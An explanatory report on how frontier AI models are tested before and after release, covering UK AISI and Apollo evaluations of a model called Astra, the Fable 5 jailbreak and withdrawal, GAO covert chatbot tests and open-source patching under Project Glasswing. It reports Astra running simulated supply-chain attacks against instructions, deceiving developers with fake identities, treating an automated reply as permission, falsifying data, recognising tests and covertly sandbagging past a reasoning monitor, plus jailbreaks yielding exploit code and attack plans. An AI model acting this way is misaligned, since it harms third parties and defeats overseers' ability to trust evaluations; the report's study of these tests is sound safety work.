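UK AISI's pre-release tests of Astra also examined what the model would do without being asked. The institute focused the test on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install or build into their own products. Models had recently attempted such attacks on real open-source projects.

The runs tested whether Astra would stay within a hacking exercise or attack outside software to get the answer. Each run used a difficult exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, but other AI models were generating every response from a simulated internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks.

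Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. In the simulation, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

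OpenAI's system card, published on release day, had given a lower figure. In it, UK AISI counted 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The two publications probably cover different sets of runs, so the comparison between models is more reliable than either absolute rate. The drop suggests that clear instructions prevent most of these attacks, but operators cannot rely on them completely, and people often write unclear instructions.

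Astra did several times worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on UK AISI's test, but it had done better on OpenAI's own. OpenAI placed a vulnerable service next to some extremely hard hacking problems and checked whether a model would attack the service to cheat. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to respect the limits people set for it.

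Both results can be correct, since they involve different temptations in different settings. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two planted services are limited evidence about other tasks. But someone who read only the company's test would have expected Astra to do better on the government's test than it did. This is the strongest case in the public record for having an independent tester. UK AISI got its result without secret information, by choosing a different situation based on incidents that had already happened.

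OpenAI released Astra despite this result and published UK AISI's findings in the system card. It relied on its standard safeguards and a new system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions when it uses tools. UK AISI said that such safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that monitoring and isolation could become less reliable as models improve.

### Short windows and late changes

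Apollo had only three days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and high-volume access for two of them. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates UK AISI's test of the model to November 10–13, shortly before its mid-November release.

Testers can run many attempts at once, so they can get many results in a short window, but they have little time to learn from them. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, so a tester with three days could finish one round of attempts but not a second that built on the first. UK AISI also ran out of time to test how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks. The 30 days allowed under the US order would help considerably if developers offered all of them.

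The model may change after the testers have finished. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company had launched the model with stricter safeguards. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Zero Energy test was run with safeguards off, so it could not measure how well the stricter ones worked. A late change can also make a model less safe, for example if a developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many legitimate customers.

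Some of what needs testing does not exist before a model is released. Twenty-six days after Astra's release, on September 29, OpenAI added a section to the model's system card about "dots", agents that use Astra and run continuously. A model that runs continuously has more opportunities to go wrong than one that answers questions, even if the weights are the same. Customers also connect the model to their own tools and data. Testers can guess at some of these uses, but others will usually appear in the first few weeks after release.

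### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests assume that a model would act the same way outside the test, but that assumption is getting weaker. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. These rates count only written mentions, so the models may have recognised the tests more often.

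Apollo's main result came from a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that Astra's low rate was not substantial evidence about its behaviour in general, because the model often recognised tests and the testing period was short.

A model that can tell it is being tested may also look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's internet was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that nobody could be harmed, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. UK AISI could not rule this out, but it noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then attacked it, so attacking only when it believes it is in a simulation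 would not make a model safe.

Making tests more realistic helps but is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, an agent confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to limit what it can reach) had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to appear less capable. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but not that it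 does so unprompted.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful because models need to write less of it. UK AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

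### What a clean result proves

If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds, they have established a limit on how often the safeguard could fail, but they haven't shown that it always works.

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually consider a result surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* for which *n* failures would not be surprising, which is close to 3/*n*. For 300 attempts, that is 1%, so a safeguard that fails once in every hundred attempts would still block all 300 about 5% of the time.

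A popular model may receive a million malicious or careless requests, and at a rate of 1%, 10,000 of them would succeed. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. The limit is much higher for expensive tests because testers run them fewer times. If a model fails all ten attempts on a cyber range, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

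The calculation gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The limit also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Apollo ran 20,000 further trials in which it explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. By the same rule, the rate under those conditions is probably below 0.015%. This is weak evidence of what the model would do without the explanation.

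Of all the parts of the calculation, the assumption that attempts are independent does the most to make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Testers working to a deadline tend to try variations on a few ideas. If their 300 attempts use only 12 distinct methods, and each method either always works or never does, the sample size is effectively 12, and the upper limit on the share of such methods that would work is about 22%.

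Real attackers also learn from each failure and share what works. Once one of them has a reliable jailbreak, the next thousand attempts are no longer independent, and most will succeed. The developer of a closed model can reduce this risk by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts, but counting failed prompts does not measure how well that works.

A better test gives the attacker several tries and lets each one build on the last. OpenAI tests for jailbreaks this way, and counts the model as safe only if it withstands every attempt up to a set limit. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a simpler version to test attacks that hide instructions in web pages, files and other material an agent reads. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

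## What has been found only after release?

Outsiders have found jailbreaks and product flaws in released models that earlier tests had not found. The best documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. By June 11, researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model on June 12 under a government order, and it returned on July 1. In November, Congress's watchdog reported that its investigators had obtained usable attack plans from four popular chatbots without the developers knowing about the test.

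### Testing Fable 5 before launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to prevent the public from using security skills that Anthropic considered better than those of nearly all human experts.

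Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on this problem in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It relied heavily on classifiers and deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With a wide margin, someone who gets only slightly past a classifier may still not reach anything dangerous, but ordinary users get more refusals.

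The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. An outside bug bounty ran to more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. But Anthropic acknowledged at launch that UK AISI had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

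Anthropic did not claim that Fable 5 would withstand narrower jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour. It said at launch that probably nobody could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### From release to withdrawal in four days

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a previously scheduled call with White House officials, and the matter escalated after that, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take a warning from Amazon seriously.

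It is unclear who started the test. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico source as saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials learned of the bypass from a test they had prompted, but only after release. The Decoder reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

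Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but it refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said that, on a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" but gave no details of the threat. A written directive followed at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had shut the models down by 10 p.m.

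David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same technique, according to a Semafor report that Financial Express summarised. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company.

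### Why an export rule cut off every user

The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from accessing the models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company could comply only by cutting off all users.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially and without public consultation, that the company now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis weak. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Jimmy Goodrich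 of the University of California told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out", since it stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*).

It is also doubtful that using a closed model counts as an export. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers, not weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign developer might train a rival model on enough of those answers, which is known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer.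 That is also possible but laborious, and Commerce does not treat sharing the running version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called its authority plausible, because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack could themselves count as controlled technology. But he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover remote access. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

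The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule. A ruling would matter for other models too, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and that exemption seems to fit an open-weight model much better than a closed one.

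### The repair

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations. It came back first presumably because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide from July 1, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

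If safeguards block 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer also has to notice people who keep trying.

The repair did not change what the model can do. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still find the flaws in Amazon's report, but the filter now catches the request and passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find those flaws too. This makes sense only if the aim is to keep users away from things only Fable 5 can do.

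Anthropic says that when it repeated the work in Amazon's report using weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a stake in the outcome, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

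### What the case is evidence for

Supporters of testing after release can point to how quickly one flaw was found and fixed. Outsiders found it within two days, though thousands of hours of earlier testing had apparently missed it. Anthropic then withdrew the model within hours and returned it with a repair 19 days later, a period that included negotiations with the government. It could do this only because it controlled every running copy.

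Supporters of earlier review can reply that the public already had the model when Amazon found the bypass, so someone with worse intentions could have found it first. Amazon is a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic could probably have asked the same researchers to attack Fable 5 before launch. That would support inviting more outsiders to test models before release, rather than relying on government testers alone.

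The case is weak evidence for either side. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the testers missed a minor bypass of a kind the company had said would exist, which is little indication of how often they miss serious ones. The case is much stronger evidence that officials had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Joseph Hoefer (2026), who works in government relations on AI, describes two ways the government could have decided whether to restrict a model. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, the government restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too.

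Anthropic's defence relied on incremental risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what other models already pose. This approach avoids burdening a company for little gain in security, but officials need current, detailed knowledge of what every other model can do. A rule based on a model's capabilities is easier to run and lets officials act before a dangerous ability spreads, after which nobody can take it back. But such a rule could cover nearly every frontier model, and Anthropic warned that applying the June standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

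The government does not seem to have followed either approach consistently. Rozenshtein noted that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, even though a capability-based rule would require doing so. CAISI could already measure what models can do, but Hoefer points out that no published standard linked its findings to particular restrictions. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

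The dispute also led Anthropic to promise more testing before release. It offered designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The partners will be able to test both the models and their safeguards alongside Anthropic's technical staff.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the ban, Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a common scale for rating jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

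| Criterion | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Results that existing tools, including weaker models, can already produce |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try and takes little skill with AI models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
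| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it confidential |

Capability gain matters most. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the assessor gives it level 0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon, or a single result serious enough to need its own response, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

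Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly. A jailbreak that led a model to find it today would score zero for capability gain, since every security scanner already detects it.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, Amazon's bypass would probably be level 0. If Sacks's description is right, it would be much higher. The scale would have given both sides a specific question that CAISI could test, namely how much Fable 5 added to what an attacker could already do with other tools, though it would not have ended the argument.

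Under the first criterion, a jailbreak in a closed model may drop to a lower level when a developer publishes a more capable open-weight model, even though attackers overall have become more capable. The scale is therefore useful for deciding how urgently to repair one closed model, but it does not measure the total danger from AI-assisted hacking.

It is still a draft by companies whose products it would rate, and it covers only cyber misuse. Anthropic proposes to use it to decide how fast to respond to a jailbreak, and promises to begin countermeasures immediately once it confirms one of the most severe class. The draft includes no level at which a government should restrict a model, so it fills only part of the gap that Hoefer identified.

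### The covert tests by Congress's watchdog

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. MeriTalk reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and two to a scenario about economic harm from an attack on the electrical grid. GAO published the results on November 18 but withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which result.

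All four chatbots' safeguards responded in some way, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours of testing. After consulting experts and doing their own research, they judged the resulting plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes that the answers also contained factual errors.

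GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not rank the chatbots. Four successes in four tests show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. If an investigator had only a 50% chance of success with each chatbot, all four tests would still succeed about 6% of the time.

The tests also did not measure how much the chatbots helped. The investigators drew on other sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and GAO did not have a second group try the same task without AI. Anthropic objected, and GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. The results are therefore good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but poor evidence of how much more dangerous a chatbot makes an attacker.

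A high refusal rate can mislead, because an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals after getting a few useful answers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes one company's discussion with GAO about more than 300 prompts. By the company's count, a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

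The results were also out of date by the time the public saw them. OpenAI said that GAO had tested an older model, and that OpenAI had since replayed the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra. It said Astra generally refused more often, and refused the requests behind the three responses that OpenAI thought had broken its policies. This is encouraging, but nobody has independently verified it, and replaying old requests is an easier test than facing an attacker who adapts.

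Unlike the official reviews described earlier, covert testing can show whether a developer would notice a stranger making the same requests. A developer that knows who the testers are has no reason to suspend their accounts. In the GAO tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safety measures or errors. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it treats paid US accounts like GAO's as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

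GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a federal agency. Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has promised early hearings on AI safety. She wants stronger safeguards before release, regular updates afterwards and reports to the police when users break the law. The government had taken Fable 5 off the market within days over its help with finding software flaws. GAO's findings, which concerned help with physical attacks, led to no comparable action.

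### Bug bounties and public red-teaming

In a bug bounty, a developer invites outsiders to look for weaknesses and pays for those that meet its rules. The developer tries to reproduce each reported weakness, judges how serious it is and fixes it, ideally before anyone else finds out. Bounties attract people with different skills and ideas, so they partly solve the problem of testers spending 300 attempts on variations of the same few methods.

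A bounty's rules strongly influence what participants report. If it rewards only universal jailbreaks, they have little reason to report a narrow one like Amazon's. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit any potential cyber jailbreak of the model. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. A quick response matters more after release, because an attacker may already be using the same technique.

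In public red-teaming, many people attack AI systems together over a short period. In October 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where about 40 researchers spent two days testing several AI systems. They found 139 new ways to get past safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A varied group can therefore find many flaws in two days, but the total doesn't measure their seriousness, which varied widely, from leaks of personal data to help with cyberattacks.

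NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Company representatives attended the event, so they could learn about weaknesses in their own systems. Other developers could not use the results to check their own systems, so much of the value of testing as a group was lost.

A small expert team can find flaws that a crowd would probably miss. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led OpenAI to fix two flaws in the released product. At first the team thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting the flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that further analysis, by people with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents, showed that an attacker could exploit them. A bug bounty hunter might well have given up sooner, since most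 programmes pay little or nothing for a flaw that seems harmless.

### Monitoring accounts

A developer can monitor accounts to find weaknesses that people are already exploiting, while testers look for ones that people could exploit. Monitoring takes place after a conversation, rather than during it as a classifier does, and can cover many conversations, so it may reveal a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking questions. The developer can then close the account, tighten a classifier or warn the authorities.

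A developer that learns of a new jailbreak technique can search for earlier users who tried it, but only if it has kept records. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says the policy has hurt its relations with customers. A bank or hospital may not want a supplier to store its requests for that long. In principle, Anthropic could have searched its records in June for signs that anyone else had used Amazon's technique. It had released Fable 5 only three days before the directive, so all the records would still have been within the 30-day period.

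An attacker can outlast a 30-day record by working slowly, and may never form a visible pattern if they spread requests over several accounts. Closing an account does not stop its owner from opening another unless the company checks identities carefully. Monitoring is probably most useful for limiting how long an attacker can exploit a jailbreak, but the GAO investigators needed less than 12 hours with each chatbot, so a developer that reviews suspicious conversations the next day may be too late.

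## Does early access let defenders repair software first?

Early access to a capable model has helped some defenders repair software first, mostly companies that maintain their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have moved much more slowly. By November 2, 2026, they had received 5,087 reports of flaws from Anthropic and were known to have patched 629, according to Anthropic (2026).

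### From a suspected flaw to a safe computer

A flaw remains dangerous until a model finds it, someone confirms it is real, the software's maintainer writes a patch, and users install the patch. Confirming a flaw means reproducing it, judging how serious it is and checking that nobody has already fixed it. The maintainer also has to make sure the patch works and does not break anything else.

A head start is the time between defenders getting a model and attackers getting an equally good one. Suppose defenders take 5 days to find a flaw, 20 to confirm it, 15 to patch it and 60 to get the patch onto most machines. They need a head start of 100 days. A better model that finds the flaw in one day saves them only four days.

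The software industry usually keeps a new flaw secret for 90 days after someone discovers it. If a patch comes sooner, the finder publishes the details about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic follows this convention, which gives users time to update. But it protects them only if attackers do not find the same flaw on their own, and attackers are more likely to find it once they have a similar model.

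### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from everyone else because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On June 2 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

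Anthropic then expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic itself put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on public sale much sooner, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Amazon's researchers soon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The length of the head start therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who could get past a closed model's safeguards might have had a comparable tool by the summer, but an attacker who relied on open-weight models would have had to wait longer, because Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading US models at hacking in July.

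Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it gave defenders little head start, because attackers already had tools that were just as good. The public evidence mostly suggests that Mythos was better. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although it may also have searched harder the second time. Mythos Preview also clearly outperformed the later Opus 4.7 on UK AISI's expert tasks.

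### Companies that fix their own code

By May 22, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two ratings. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did. A new release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

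These companies can patch the flaws they find without outside help, and they have paid engineers and an established way to send updates to customers. These advantages matter at least as much as which model they use. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so a company willing to fix its own code could make a lot of progress without early access.

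It is hard to tell how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly, and that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Glasswing may therefore have achieved more than the public figures suggest.

### The queue in open-source software

Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms check some of the findings and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for them.

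A message published by Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists on software security, preserves most of Anthropic's figures from May.

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches that Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |

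Between these dates, Anthropic added about 91 suspected flaws and sent about 21 reports a day, while maintainers produced about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The actual backlog is smaller because some reports are wrong or too minor to act on, and some maintainers release fixes without announcing them.

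The first delay is in confirming and reporting flaws. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about one in six, and judged 6,009 of them real. But only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported because it and the firms lack the capacity.

Anthropic has published an average time only for patching. In May it said that flaws of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because it could include only the quick repairs. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them.

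Anthropic said the number of patches in May was low because it was early in the 90-day period, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason was much weaker by November, more than five months after Anthropic sent the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, fewer than 40% would have been fixed. However, Anthropic had sent most of the early reports without an independent check, so maintainers may have had good reason to reject some.

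Early access had some value despite the low patch rate. Without it, attackers and defenders would have started searching at the same time, and the maintainers would have had no more help than they have now. Each of the 629 patches protects people who install it, whatever model an attacker uses later.

### How useful are the findings?

Patrick Garrity tracks the project for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at 217 rather than 629. Garrity took his count from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that gives details of each flaw only after its disclosure period ends. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November and had received only occasional updates, so it may be missing some patches. Cornelißen compared the two sets of figures and concluded that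 VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading.

The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as flaws that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. Garrity treats them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, but the definition doesn't support that reading. Better evidence of lost time comes from Garrity's earlier article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them.

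The security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. That figure includes flaws that were already known and ones that the maintainer will probably never fix, so it is a weak measure of how much a report helps. Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would have a poor idea of which flaws to fix first.

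Garrity has traced 442 CVEs, the standard public identifiers for known flaws, to Anthropic. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the flaws. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, few of the flaws may have been useful to attackers, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. The low number of known exploits is therefore only weak evidence for or against Glasswing.

### The people who write the patches

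Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* summarises a report that lists 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send bug reports more slowly so they have time to design patches.

Michał Górny, who helps develop a version of Linux called Gentoo, writes in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that even after maintainers throw out the junk reports, they have to decide how much each remaining flaw matters and whether a suggested fix is safe. The answers can depend on how other people use the software, which the maintainer may not know. If a flaw already has a CVE with an exaggerated severity score, security scanners keep warning users about it, and the users complain to the maintainer.

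Better reports reduce this work but do not remove it. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called the AI reports of about 18 months ago "appalling". He now considers Anthropic's reports as good as human-written ones, and sometimes better, especially when they include a working demonstration that an engineer can check at once. But according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic did not describe a vulnerability. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

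In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a faster route that sends a model's findings straight to maintainers who sign up. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong (Help Net Security, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). But Anthropic recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). It removes the delay before a report arrives, so it is least useful to projects with the longest queues.

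Money could help more if it pays for people's time. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort and fix flaws, announced in March and funded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but somebody who knows the software still has to check it. In Higgins's *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says that whoever finds a flaw should also help to create and test the fix.

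### A patch can also help attackers

Once a maintainer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack people who have not updated. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview could produce working attacks from flaws that were known but not yet widely patched. A large batch of patches can therefore make people who update slowly less safe for a while, even as it protects everyone who updates quickly.

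Defenders were behind attackers before Glasswing began. In March the security company Mandiant said that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a way to exploit the flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. Users are protected only once they install a patch, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not show how many people have done so.

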